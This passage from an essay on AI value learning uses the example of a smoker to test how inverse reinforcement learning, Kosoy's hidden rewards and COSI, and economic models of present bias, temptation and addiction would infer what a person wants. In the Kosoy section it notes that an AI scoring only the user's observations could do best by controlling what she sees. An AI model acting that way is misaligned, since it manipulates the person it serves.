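Asking people doesn't avoid the problem. An AI could show the smoker pictures of possible worlds and have her rank them. She would rank a world with mass graves in the news low, but might not notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI could then conclude that she wants atrocities kept quiet. It could ask her to rank its possible actions instead, but she would need to predict their effects. Some actions might not even fit into her model of the world, just as a premodern farmer could not have judged a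 proposal for genetic engineering.

Her behaviour also gives incomplete evidence of what she wants, even if she is perfectly rational, because it depends only on her estimates and on things she thinks she can affect. She may care whether a stranger in a distant city is happy, but her choices can't show it if nothing she does will ever affect him. And she can want something without ever finding out whether she got it. Somebody who pays to have her name engraved on a spacecraft wants it to be there, even if she would never learn that the engravers had left it off.

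Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that part of what people value lies in how they divide up their options. Her example is Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish household and still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy for lunch. If she instead asked whether she wanted something spicy, she might choose a different meal. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values aspects of her former religious life, even though she has disavowed its rules. One could equally call the question a leftover habit. But an engineer who sets up inverse reinforcement learning with the states "spicy" and "mild" has assumed, before seeing any data, that the distinction between meat and dairy is not part of what she values.

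### Kosoy's hidden rewards

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy lists "value ontology" among the main open problems and says that humans probably value things they don't observe. The problem also affects COSI, Kosoy's protocol for "superimitation", which means finding a user and pursuing her goals better than she does. In one simple version, the AI acts alongside the user, sees everything she observes and does, and maximises her utility function. Kosoy admits that this is an experience machine. If her function scores only what she observes, the AI does best by controlling what she observes. Another version applies her function to the AI's own, richer observations. Kosoy objects that an AI with the apparent experience of a person enjoying herself is very different from a person having that experience.

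An obvious remedy is to score each history by the expected utility of the world given that history, much as Hibbard does. Kosoy has several objections. Averaging over possible universes hides which one the agent is in, so a guarantee of good average results may not hold in the actual universe. The smoker and the AI also have different observations, so there is no natural way to say that a function over her observations expresses the same preferences as a function over the AI's.

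Kosoy's alternative, called hidden rewards, starts from the fact that people learn. As Kosoy wrote in a review of *The Pointers Problem*, a person has a prior over many models of the world, and her utility function must apply to all of them. It can do so if she has a coarse model, her ontology, that contains just the states she cares about and leaves open much of how they change. For the smoker, these might be "Ines is happy" and "Ines is unhappy", with a reward r for each. Every hypothesis in her prior then comes with a map ι from its own detailed states to the ontology, and the reward in a detailed state s is

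r(ι(s))

A hypothesis about brain chemistry would include a map specifying which chemical states count as Ines being happy. De Blanc's agent has to look for such a map after it changes its theory, but the agent here only considers theories that already have one. Kosoy calls the reward hidden because the smoker might never observe it.

However, the ontology restricts what the smoker can believe. If every state in it includes an Ines, the smoker can't consider the possibility that a con man invented Ines, unless she reads some feature of his scheme as Ines's mood. Kosoy asks why the real world should agree with an arbitrary feature of somebody's values, and therefore looks for "undogmatic" ontologies, which are compatible with anything the agent might observe. Kosoy has since found a way to construct many undogmatic ontologies that an agent could learn to act on. But learning is still harder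 than with visible rewards, and may fail even in environments where every mistake is reversible. To use hidden rewards in COSI, Kosoy would also need a way to infer the smoker's ontology, since nobody can ask her to write it down.

### Utility over computations

Under formal computational realism, Kosoy's theory of which computations a universe runs, utility could be a function of which computations are running and what they output. Those inputs don't depend on anyone's ontology. If minds are computations, whether Ines is happy depends on which programs are running. The forged messages don't involve those programs unless the forger simulates her in great detail. The smoker and the AI can have preferences over the same programs even if their senses and theories of physics differ. Someone must still specify which programs count as a happy Ines, so part of the pointers problem remains. Kosoy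 has also doubted whether it is reasonable to apply this theory to humans.

The original theory included a monotonicity principle, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls bizarre. Under this principle, running more computations can never make things worse. The theory can establish that the universe runs a program but can never rule it out, because a closer look might reveal some small feature of the world that depends on the program's output. The agent also judges each policy by the worst case that its beliefs allow. If it hates a program that simulates a person in agony, the worst case is that the program is running no matter what the agent does, so the hatred can't affect its choices.

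Write H for the computations of Ines being happy and M for those of her being miserable at other times. The principle requires

U(neither) ≤ U(M) ≤ U(H and M), and U(H) ≤ U(H and M)

A miserable Ines is then at least as good as no Ines, and adding misery to a happy life never makes it worse. The smoker, like most people, would disagree. The principle also has the odd consequences that the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome and that death is the worst outcome for a selfish agent. Kosoy and Alexander Appel offered several tentative explanations, including that something was wrong with the theory and that humans don't think of themselves as just another part of the physical universe.

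For COSI, the principle meant the AI could ignore any negative value the user placed on running a computation. Kosoy thought this might not matter much, because the AI would have no strong incentive to run such computations itself. But the smoker would also want it to stop other people from making Ines suffer. An AI that ignored suffering would stop them only if doing so allowed something else the smoker valued.

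Kosoy has since reported a seemingly satisfactory solution, and an article on a non-monotonic version of the theory appeared in April 2025. Without the principle, an agent can count the running of a computation as bad, so the smoker's utility function can include her wish for Ines's misery to end. Kosoy no longer has to explain how human values could obey the principle, but must decide how to model the user. If the user is an agent who, like AIXI, starts from her own actions and observations, COSI will need a rule for translating her utility function into one over computations.

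## What does a definition make of weakness of will?

The smoker sometimes lights a cigarette while thinking that she shouldn't. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will, which means acting against one's own judgement of what is best. It is a problem for anyone inferring what people want from what they do, because her action conflicts with her judgement.

### Acting against judgement and breaking a resolution

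Socrates thought akrasia impossible, and in 1970 the philosopher Donald Davidson explained why that view is so tempting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), Davidson defined an akratic action as one that a person does intentionally, while believing that she could do something else and judging that the alternative would be better, all things considered. Two plausible principles seem to rule this out:

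- If she wants to do A more than B and believes she is free to do either, she will do A if she intentionally does either.
- If she judges that A would be better than B, she wants to do A more than B.

Together they imply that nobody intentionally does what she judges to be worse. Davidson's solution was to distinguish two judgements. The smoker may see that her reasons, taken together, favour abstaining without concluding that she should abstain, much as a detective may see that the evidence points to the colonel without deciding that he did it. Critics reply that some people do reach the conclusion and act against it. Michael Bratman's example is Sam, who has drunk much of a bottle of wine, says it would be best to stop, and goes on drinking.

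Revealed preference theory applies the first principle in reverse, inferring from the fact that she smoked that she wanted to smoke more than she wanted to abstain. It therefore can't account for akrasia, and neither can inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with a perfectly optimal planner. A Boltzmann planner allows for random slips, but not for a woman who regularly smokes while thinking that she shouldn't. A definition can account for akrasia only if it includes a model of people's systematic errors.

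The philosopher Richard Holton argues in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* that weakness of will is a different failing from akrasia. He imagines a man who is convinced that he should give up meat but doesn't. If the man has never intended to give it up and cheerfully admits that he is inconsistent, he is akratic but not weak-willed. He is weak-willed if he keeps vowing to stop and keeps giving in. For Holton, weakness of will means unreasonably abandoning a resolution, which is an intention that one forms in order to withstand later temptation. (Holton later called it rash to have claimed that this is all people ordinarily mean by the term, in *What in the world is weakness of will?*)

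The smoker can also have one failing without the other. Suppose she resolves on Sunday to stop, but by Tuesday her craving has led her to believe that one more cigarette would be best. If she then smokes, she breaks her resolution but doesn't act against her judgement, because her judgement has changed. An observer who sees only her smoking can't detect either failing, since detecting akrasia requires knowing what she thinks while she smokes, and detecting a broken resolution requires knowing what she intended on Sunday.

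### Present bias

Economists often model broken resolutions with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which adds a one-off reduction in the value of everything that isn't happening now:

U = r₀ + b(γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

γ is the ordinary discount factor, and b, which economists usually write as β, is the present bias. When b = 1, the formula reduces to ordinary discounting. Suppose the smoker has b = 0.5 and, for simplicity, γ = 1. A cigarette gives her a pleasure of 6 when she smokes it and a harm of 10 later.

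| How she evaluates the cigarette | Pleasure | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day before | 3 | −5 | −2 |
| With the cigarette in her hand | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| Without present bias | 6 | −10 | −4 |

Abstaining is worth 0. On Monday, the formula gives smoking on Tuesday a value below 0, so a smoker plans to abstain. By Tuesday that value has risen above 0, and she smokes. The formula, the pleasure she gets from smoking and the harm it does her are the same on both days.

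An AI that used Monday's evaluation would keep cigarettes away from her, and one that used Tuesday's would offer her one. The formula doesn't determine which evaluation is hers. Economists often judge her welfare by the total without present bias, since it agrees with what she thinks whenever the cigarette is still in the future. That is a reasonable but normative assumption. Someone could reply that she appreciates the pleasure properly only when it is close.

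The formula also doesn't describe akrasia in Davidson's sense. On Tuesday she values smoking above abstaining, so she smokes. If she thinks as she lights up that she is making a mistake, the formula doesn't include that thought.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that even the word "optimal" becomes ambiguous for such a person. In their example, a gym membership costs 1, exercising costs 16 and the benefits afterwards are worth 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t. At the start, buying a membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home for 0. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. She might behave in any of three ways:

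- A resolute person sticks to her original plan, buys the membership and exercises.
- A naive person buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home.
- A sophisticated person foresees that she would go home and doesn't buy it.

All three would act alike with ordinary exponential discounting. Here, they behave differently although their rewards are the same, so an observer needs to know both how a person discounts and how she anticipates her own lapses.

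Skalse and Abate proved that in nearly all environments, even an observer who knows exactly how a person discounts and plans generally cannot determine her rewards well enough to work out what she would do under a different form of discounting. Suppose the observer knows that the smoker's present bias is 0.5 and that she values smoking 1 more than abstaining when she has a cigarette in her hand. A pleasure of 6 and a harm of 10 would fit, but so would a pleasure of 1 and no harm. Without present bias, smoking would be worth −4 in the first case and 1 in the second.

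Seeing what she does the day before would help. She has a reason to throw her cigarettes away on Monday if she expects a harm of 10, but not if she expects none. But the theorem allows any action to have its own reward, so the observer must also assume that she doesn't simply enjoy throwing them away.

### Inferring biases and preferences together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to infer people's biases along with their preferences. They point out that a model could predict a daily smoker's behaviour well and still miss that she wishes to quit. In their model, a person has a utility function, beliefs that may be false, a degree of hyperbolic discounting, a level of random noise and a type, which can be naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. The program starts with a range of possibilities for each and uses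 Bayes' theorem to find the combinations that best explain what the person does.

Two imaginary people, Alice and Beth, walk through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice sets out along the shortest route to the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to the nearer branch. The program infers that either her behaviour is very noisy or she is naive, and that if she is naive, she values the café only slightly more than the doughnuts. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop, as a sophisticated person would.

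Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with those of human judges. In one experiment, 120 people first saw evidence that the walker liked the café best and then rated explanations of the two routes. They rated temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In another, 71 people saw one of the routes without this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the program also ranked temptation lower. A single route was therefore weak evidence of temptation, even though the designers had built that possibility into the model.

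The last experiment comes closest to the smoker's case. The walker ate doughnuts on two days out of three and took the long route to the café on the other. The program gave a probability of 59% that she preferred the café, whereas a model without time inconsistency would infer that she preferred doughnuts. Among 50 human judges, 54% chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, which is compatible with an even split. The 54% is also a share of people, while the program's 59% is a probability, so the two figures measure different things. The result shows that there are sensible ways to interpret choices besides counting them, but it is little evidence that the program found the right answer.

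The program can conclude that Alice prefers the café because Evans and colleagues define a preference as the utility before discounting. A designer who defined it as the discounted utility at the moment of choice could run the same inference and conclude that Alice preferred the doughnut. *Learning (meta-)preferences* makes a similar point about cooperative IRL, which assumes that people know their true reward and try to maximise it. If someone says one thing and does another, nothing in the design gives her words more weight than her actions.

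*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, a more recent paper, relaxes the assumption of near-optimal behaviour in another way. It gives guarantees for inferring the rewards of someone still learning how to get what she wants. In its models, her mistakes fade as she gains experience. This fits a novice cook better than a weak-willed person, who may break the same resolution every year for decades.

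### Commitment as evidence

If the smoker pays to restrict her future choices, she seems to favor what she wants now over what she expects to want later. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested this kind of commitment with a bank in the Philippines, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006). They offered 710 clients an account that locked up their savings until a date or an amount that the client had chosen. It paid no extra interest, yet 28% opened one. Women whose survey answers showed more patience about future choices than about immediate ones were more likely to open one, as the theory of present bias predicts. After a year, savings in the group offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group.

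Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered a similar contract to smokers, also in the Philippines. *A triple test for behavioral economics models and public health policy* cites it as a case of people seeking to constrain themselves. Smokers paid money into an account and got it back after six months if they passed a nicotine test. Otherwise it went to charity. About 11% of smokers offered the contract signed up, and the offer raised the share who passed the test by 3 percentage points. If the offer affected only those who signed, roughly a quarter of them stopped smoking because of it. The difference remained in surprise tests at twelve months, when the smokers had no money at stake. That is better evidence of what they wanted than the six-month result, because the threat of losing money could make almost anyone stop for six months, even someone who didn't want to quit.

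However, people also sign contracts that make little sense as protection against temptation. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 gym members contracts that penalised them for going too rarely, and others that penalised them for going too often. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less, though someone who worries about being lazy has no reason to want a penalty for going too often. The researchers attribute part of the demand to noise in how people value contracts and to mistaken beliefs about their own time inconsistency. Take-up was hardly related to how time-inconsistent people were, and it fell when the researchers made them more aware of their inconsistency.

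The contracts did increase exercise. Spika, Wickström Östervall and colleagues, in *Put a bet on it*, likewise found that offering contracts with money at stake raised visits to a Stockholm gym by 21%. But a contract can change what people do without showing what they wanted. In John's *When Commitment Fails*, low-income savers chose their own savings plans and penalties, and 55% defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set the penalties too low to work. *Conquering the inner couch potato* reports that a model in which commitment boosts motivation fitted people's decisions to commit themselves in effort and waiting tasks better than one in which it guards against weak willpower.

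An observer therefore shouldn't conclude from one signed contract that the smoker disapproves of her own smoking. She may have misunderstood the contract or signed it to please whoever offered it. Stronger evidence would be that she committed herself repeatedly, turned down contracts that penalised quitting, and kept to the plan after the penalty had expired. Her failure to sign wouldn't show that she was content to smoke, because a naive person expects to resist temptation and sees no need for help.

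### Preferences over menus

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave this kind of evidence a mathematical form in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001). They considered preferences over menus, which are sets of options from which a person will choose later. A standard utility function values a menu at the value of its best item, so adding an option can never make a menu worse. For someone who faces temptation, it can. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula for the value of a menu M is:

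W(M) = max over x in M of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in M of v(y)

The function u gives the value of an option when nothing else is available, and v measures how tempting it is. The person chooses the option with the highest sum of u and v. If she picks something other than the most tempting option, the difference in v between that option and her choice is the utility she loses by resisting temptation.

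Suppose that for the smoker, abstaining has u = 0 and v = 0, and smoking has u = −2 and v = 1. A house without cigarettes is worth 0 to her, and being forced to smoke is worth −2. If she has cigarettes and is free to choose, she abstains, because u + v is 0 for abstaining and −1 for smoking. But resisting lowers her utility by 1, so having the choice is worth −1. She would give up as much as 1 unit of utility to get the cigarettes out of the house, even though she isn't going to smoke them. If v for smoking rises to 3, she smokes, and having the choice is worth −2, the same as being forced to smoke.

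Her final choices show only that she abstains at one level of temptation and smokes at the other. Her choices between menus also show that she would rather not have the option to smoke. The model comes closer to akrasia than present bias does, because its two functions conflict at the same moment, and it explains why resisting takes effort. With present bias alone, a woman who is certain to resist gains nothing by emptying the cupboard.

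But u is only her ranking of the options when temptation is out of reach, and calling that ranking what she wants takes a further assumption. Gul and Pesendorfer offered the model as an account of choice, and it would fit equally well if the temptation came from her better side. People also have other reasons to prefer one menu to another. Someone unsure what she will want tomorrow may prefer more options, and someone who hates making decisions may prefer fewer.

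### When the lapse is the better choice

A lapse can also be wiser than the judgement it goes against, which philosophers call inverse akrasia. Their standard example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing he ought to turn him in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Huck's judgement rests on the supposed property rights of Jim's owner and ignores much else, including his affection for Jim. An AI that gave priority to Huck's judgement would help him hand Jim over.

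Nomy Arpaly gives a less dramatic example. Emily has always thought that she should finish her doctorate in chemistry. She is restless and sad, and her talents lie elsewhere, but she dismisses those feelings each time she reconsiders. One day she quits on impulse, against her judgement. Arpaly argues that a person's best judgement is "just another belief", and that Emily acts rationally because quitting fits more of her beliefs and desires than staying does. Defenders of the traditional view reply that, however well things turn out, Emily's reasoning is defective because she ignored her own conclusion.

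Both sides can be right, since one is assessing what she did and the other how she came to do it. What she did matters more for a definition of her utility function. If Arpaly is right, a designer can't solve the problem of akrasia by always trusting judgement over action. Trusting whatever takes the most willpower doesn't help either, since someone can be strong-willed in acting *against* her best judgement, as Yao (2017) notes in *Strong-willed Akrasia*.

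Arpaly's test of overall fit favours methods that look at everything a person does. Emily's boredom in the laboratory and her enjoyment of other things would count as evidence alongside her stated plan. The test works less well for the smoker, because smoking twenty cigarettes a day, and the habits that go with it, fit well with wanting to smoke.

### One agent or several

Someone who plans on Monday not to smoke, then smokes on Tuesday, may be a different agent on each day. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy suggests that this may not require a more complicated theory, because superrationality may effectively make the agents behave as one. Superrational agents cooperate because each knows that the others reason the same way and will reach the same decision.

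The smoker example shows how this could work. With a cigarette in her hand, smoking today and abstaining tomorrow is worth 1. Smoking on both days is worth 1 + 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −1, and abstaining on both is worth 0. Today's self would therefore most like to smoke now and have tomorrow's self abstain. But tomorrow's self will face the same choice, with more days to come, and will reason in the same way. If both selves must make the same choice, she can only smoke on both days or abstain on both, and abstaining is worth more. The result is a single agent who doesn't smoke, although each of her selves has a present bias.

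The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes something similar in real people but sees it as a bargain they have to maintain. A person predicts her future behaviour from what she does today, so she treats today's cigarette as a precedent and makes personal rules about what counts as a lapse. Holton points out that this requires her to believe both that she will quit for good if she resists this cigarette and that she never will if she doesn't. Both beliefs are doubtful. The first few weeks may get harder as they go on, and many people stop only after several attempts. Once she realises this, she can smoke today and still reasonably expect to stop later.

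Superrationality would rule out such exceptions, but people make them all the time. If the smoker's successive selves acted as one agent, she would have stopped long ago. Kosoy's suggestion therefore describes what her selves could agree on better than what they do. The terms of an actual bargain can also be hard to infer from her behavior. If she smokes only on Sundays with her sister, that might be a weekly lapse, a concession that keeps the other six days free of cigarettes, or exactly what she wants.

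Holton doubts that bargaining explains strength of will. If it did, keeping a resolution would be one desire winning over another, but it usually feels like an effort *against* a desire. He thinks people succeed mainly by refusing to reconsider. In Walter Mischel's experiments, children could have one biscuit at once or two if they waited. They did worse when they could see either reward. Many of those who managed to wait sang or covered their eyes, and one took a nap. Holton also relied on evidence that willpower tires like a muscle, which later research has called into question. But the children's tactics suggest that someone may keep a resolution by not thinking about it, without any negotiation between her present and future selves.

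Kosoy's protocol, computational superimitation (COSI), accepts only hypotheses with a single user, so it would have trouble in practice if a person did contain several agents. An agent detector that counted the planner and the smoker in one person separately might find two users and reject the correct hypothesis.

### What IRL and the agency measure would return

With a standard Boltzmann planner, IRL would return a reward function that favours smoking, and would treat the smoker's payment for a stop-smoking programme as noise or as a preference for such programmes. With a present-biased planner and some evidence of her plans, IRL could recover a pleasure of 6 and a harm of 10. An AI that used these values without the bias to choose for her would help her stop. A planner that treats impulsive acts as errors would also serve the smoker well, but it would class Emily's decision to leave the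 laboratory as an error, and an AI using it would send her back.

Kosoy's agency measure scores a policy by the expected utility of whole histories, calculated from the start. A person whose evaluation changes between Monday and Tuesday therefore doesn't fit any simple goal exactly. Suppose the smoker's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. The figures below are invented, but they follow the same rules as those for the animal that avoided water.

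| Utility function | Its description length | Shortest policy that does at least as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay healthy | 50 | 500 | 450 |
| Smoke | 40 | 850 | 810 |
| Smoke and pay for stop-smoking programmes | 70 | 950 | 880 |

The goal of staying healthy scores badly because a much simpler policy could match her poor results. The highest-scoring goal is one in which she values both smoking and trying to stop for their own sake. An AI that pursued it would keep supplying her with cigarettes and enrol her in one quitting programme after another.

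Kosoy would probably blame the lapses on limited computing power or on something outside the person's thinking. Limited computing power doesn't explain this smoker's lapses, since she already knows what the cigarette will do to her, and more computing power wouldn't change her present bias. The second explanation is more promising. If the agent detector drew the person's boundary around the part of her that plans and makes resolutions, the urge to smoke would belong to the environment, and her attempts to stop would count as competent attempts to overcome an obstacle. But nobody has shown that the measure would put the boundary there. If it did so for everyone, Huck's affection for Jim could also be counted as part of the environment.

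## Does a definition mistake addiction for desire?

When the smoker lights a cigarette while thinking she shouldn't, her judgement is at least some evidence that the action doesn't reflect what she wants. But she smokes most of her twenty cigarettes a day without that thought. Whether smoking those reflects what she wants depends on how addiction works, and economists and neuroscientists have proposed very different mechanisms.

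### Rational addiction, cues and wanting

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argue that even strongly addicted people are usually following a consistent plan to maximise utility. In their model, past smoking leaves behind a stock S of lasting effects, which changes over time according to

dS/dt = c − δS

where c is how much she smokes now and δ is the rate at which the effects wear off. A larger stock lowers her utility but makes the next cigarette worth more to her. Smoking today leads her to smoke more in future when

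(σ + 2δ)α_cs > −α_ss

Here σ is her impatience, α_cs measures how strongly past smoking raises the value of another cigarette, and −α_ss measures how much more harm each addition to the stock does than the last. Impatient people are therefore more prone to harmful addictions.

A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose that a day of smoking leaves her with the habit on the next day, a day without cigarettes frees her of it, and her utility for each day is as follows:

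| | Abstain | Smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Without the habit | 10 | 12 |
| With the habit | 2 | 8 |

The habit makes smoking less enjoyable but makes going without it much worse. With a discount factor of 0.6, smoking every day is worth 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20 once she has the habit. Stopping is worth 2 today and 10 on every later day, for a discounted total of 17, so she keeps smoking. If she had never smoked, abstaining would be worth 25 and taking up smoking 24, so she wouldn't have started. Becker and Murphy use this dependence on the past to explain how a temporary event, such as peer pressure in adolescence or stress in a war, can leave a rational person permanently addicted. Critics point out that many addicts are miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be unhappier without the drug.

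The woman in the example can truthfully say that she would like to be a non-smoker, since 10 is better than 8, but the withdrawal outweighs the benefit for her. An AI could help by making it easier to stop. If nicotine patches raised the value of her first day without cigarettes from 2 to 6, stopping would be worth 21 and she would choose it. Taking her cigarettes away without easing the withdrawal would make her worse off.

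*Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) starts from the premise that addicts' drug use is frequently a mistake. Experience with a drug sensitises people to cues, such as the sight of a kiosk that sells cigarettes, and a cue can trigger use whatever the person prefers. Addicts know this and manage it, for example by walking to work along a different street to avoid the kiosk. On this theory, a smoker's choices reveal her utility function only when no cue has triggered them.

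The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish *wanting* a drug from *liking* it. They argue that repeated use sensitises the brain's dopamine system, so cues produce stronger urges even if the drug gives no more pleasure than before. In a 2000 experiment, Cindy Wyvell and Berridge increased dopamine activity in one part of rats' brains. The rats worked much harder for sugar when they met a cue for it, but their facial reactions to its taste showed no increase in pleasure.

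Berridge and Aldridge relate this to four kinds of utility: how much a person expects to like something (predicted utility), how strongly she is drawn to choose it (decision utility), how much she likes it when she gets it (experienced utility), and how much she remembers liking it (remembered utility). They argue that a cue can change decision utility in particular. The smoker could then choose a cigarette that she doesn't expect to enjoy and doesn't enjoy.

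Suppose she passes a kiosk on nine mornings out of ten and buys a packet each time. On the tenth she works from home and buys nothing. All three theories fit this record.

| Theory | Why she buys only on the nine mornings | Value of smoking in her utility function | What an AI should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | From home, the trip to the kiosk isn't worth the trouble | Positive while she has the habit | Supply her, and look for an easier way to stop |
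| Cue-triggered use | At home, no cue triggers her | Negative, if she prefers to abstain when calm | Plan a route that avoids the kiosk |
| Wanting without liking | At home, no cue raises her urge | High for decision utility, low for experienced utility | Depends on which utility counts |

IRL with a standard planner infers utility from choices, so it would recover something like decision utility. A designer could use experienced utility instead, but that would leave out whatever the smoker cares about beyond her own experience, such as whether Ines is really happy.

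### What could separate the theories

Becker and Murphy suggest a test based on future prices. If smoking now raises the value of smoking later, a smoker who looks ahead will cut down as soon as she learns that cigarettes will cost more. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi found that smokers respond to the next period's price. But *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (Gruber and Mullainathan 2002) points out that this finding rules out only people who ignore the future altogether. A smoker with present bias also looks ahead, so she would respond as well.

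Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person fell by 34% in the eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on the health risks of smoking. Many smokers evidently care about harm that is decades away, but that doesn't mean the cigarettes they still smoke are part of a consistent plan.

Smokers' forecasts of their own behaviour are harder to reconcile with rational addiction. Gruber and Mullainathan cite a survey of American high-school seniors who smoked, in which 56% said they wouldn't be smoking five years later. Only 31% of that group had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a packet a day, 74% of those who had expected to quit were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who had expected to continue. A person with a consistent plan should predict their own smoking more accurately, although a defender of the theory could argue that teenagers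 underestimate how addictive cigarettes are and plan rationally from that false belief.

If the smoker buys fewer cigarettes when the kiosk hides them behind a shutter, the cue theories can explain it, but so can Becker and Murphy. They allow events other than smoking to add to the stock, and could treat the sight of cigarettes as one of those events. A better test is whether, on a calm evening, she would ask the kiosk to refuse to serve her in the morning. A refusal will hurt her if the sight of cigarettes makes smoking more valuable to her, but help her if it triggers a mistake. Her request would be the same kind of evidence as a commitment contract, with the same weaknesses.

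### Cigarette taxes and happiness

The theories also differ on whether a cigarette tax is good for smokers. A tax can only hurt a rational addict, because if smoking less made her better off, she could smoke less without the tax. It can help a smoker who has present bias and knows it, since it makes future cigarettes less tempting. If a cue makes someone smoke whatever the price, the tax just makes her pay more. Purchases can't settle this, since both a rational addict and a smoker with present bias buy less when the price goes up, so Gruber and Mullainathan looked at happiness instead.

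Gruber and Mullainathan used national surveys from the United States (1973 to 1998) and Canada (1985 to 1998, covering 100,663 people) that asked people how happy they were. They could see whether happiness changed with cigarette taxes because states and provinces had changed those taxes at different times. They estimated each person's probability of smoking from characteristics such as age, education and income, then tested whether a tax made likely smokers happier relative to everyone else. Comparing actual smokers with non-smokers would have been misleading, because a tax affects who smokes.

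Each extra cent of cigarette tax lowered the proportion of predicted smokers who were unhappy by 0.156 percentage points in the United States and 0.048 in Canada, relative to people who were unlikely to smoke. The results held up when the researchers accounted for unemployment, local trends and other taxes, such as those on beer and petrol.

The effects are so large that they are hard to take at face value. The researchers extrapolate that a 60% reduction in smoking would eliminate unhappiness among American smokers. They consider large effects plausible because smoking does so much harm.

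A rational addict might also report being happier after a tax, even though the tax made her worse off. In the earlier example, suppose a tax makes each day of smoking worth 2 less. For a woman with the habit, smoking every day is now worth 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 and stopping is worth 17, so she stops. The tax leaves her 3 worse off, since smoking every day was worth 20 before. But from the second day on, her daily utility is 10 instead of 8, so she would tell an interviewer she was happier. Gruber and Mullainathan considered long-run effects of this kind and concluded that they were inconsistent with the data.

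In a later European study, *Smoking Bans, Cigarette Prices and Life Satisfaction* (2015), Reto Odermatt and Alois Stutzer found instead that higher cigarette prices reduced the life satisfaction of likely smokers in 40 countries and regions. Smoking bans increased the life satisfaction of smokers who wanted to quit. Bernheim and Rangel's theory would predict both results, because a ban removes cues and a higher price doesn't. Large studies have found opposite effects of price, so data on reported happiness don't yet establish which theory is right about most smokers. Different theories may well be right about different people.

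### Engagement and what users want

Social media companies face the same problem with much more data. When they use clicks and viewing time to learn what people want, they are inferring preferences from behaviour, usually assuming that people spend time on what they value.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested that assumption in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment on how about 2,000 American adults used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, web browsers and YouTube. Some participants temporarily earned $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use. They kept using the apps less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is habit-forming. Other participants got a tool for limiting their own future screen time. It substantially reduced their use even though they had no financial reason to set limits, which suggests that they had been spending more time on the apps than they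 wanted to.

The Hamilton Project (2026) reports that the researchers fitted an economic model to these results and attributed 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems made worse by habit. Participants who cut down were also less likely to lose sleep because of their phones or use them mindlessly, and their overall well-being improved modestly. The evidence suggests that people pay little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems, whereas the addicts in Becker and Murphy's model foresee both.

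The 31% depends on the model as well as the experiment, and time limits don't always work this way. The newsletter article *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes experiments in which people who set themselves a limit generally spent *more* time on the activity, perhaps because the limit became a target. Only very low limits reduced the time spent. The tasks took a few minutes, so the results are weak evidence about months of phone use, but they show that a limit can change behaviour without revealing how much time a person wanted to spend.

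In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan explain how usage data can mislead even a platform that aims only to serve its users. They model a user with two decision-making systems, one impulsive and one reflective. The impulsive system can keep her scrolling after the reflective one would have stopped, so her time on the platform depends both on how valuable the content is and on how hard it is to put down.

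Suppose an hour of the smoker's time is worth 6 units of value to her. She spends 10 minutes on one feed and gets 5 units from it, so after subtracting 1 for her time, she gains 4. She spends 40 minutes on another and gets 2, so she loses 2. A platform that measures minutes will rate the second feed four times as highly as the first. Better articles would also keep her reading for longer, so more engagement isn't always bad. In the model, whether a rise in engagement helps users depends on which features of the content produced it, and a platform can't tell that from minutes alone.

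In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter users engage with to what they say they want. The researchers showed users posts chosen by the platform's engagement-based algorithm and posts from a chronological feed. The algorithm amplified angry posts that were hostile to political opponents, and users didn't prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking by stated preferences reduced the hostility but may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. Users' ratings are also imperfect evidence of what they want, since people may be reluctant to admit that they enjoy hostile arguments.

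Legal action has focused on the platforms' intentions. In March 2026, Meta and Google were found liable in *K.G.M. v. Meta* for deliberately designing addictive platforms, according to a policy brief by Allcott and colleagues. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, however, a company could sincerely try to give users what they want and still build an addictive product because it assumes the wrong planner.

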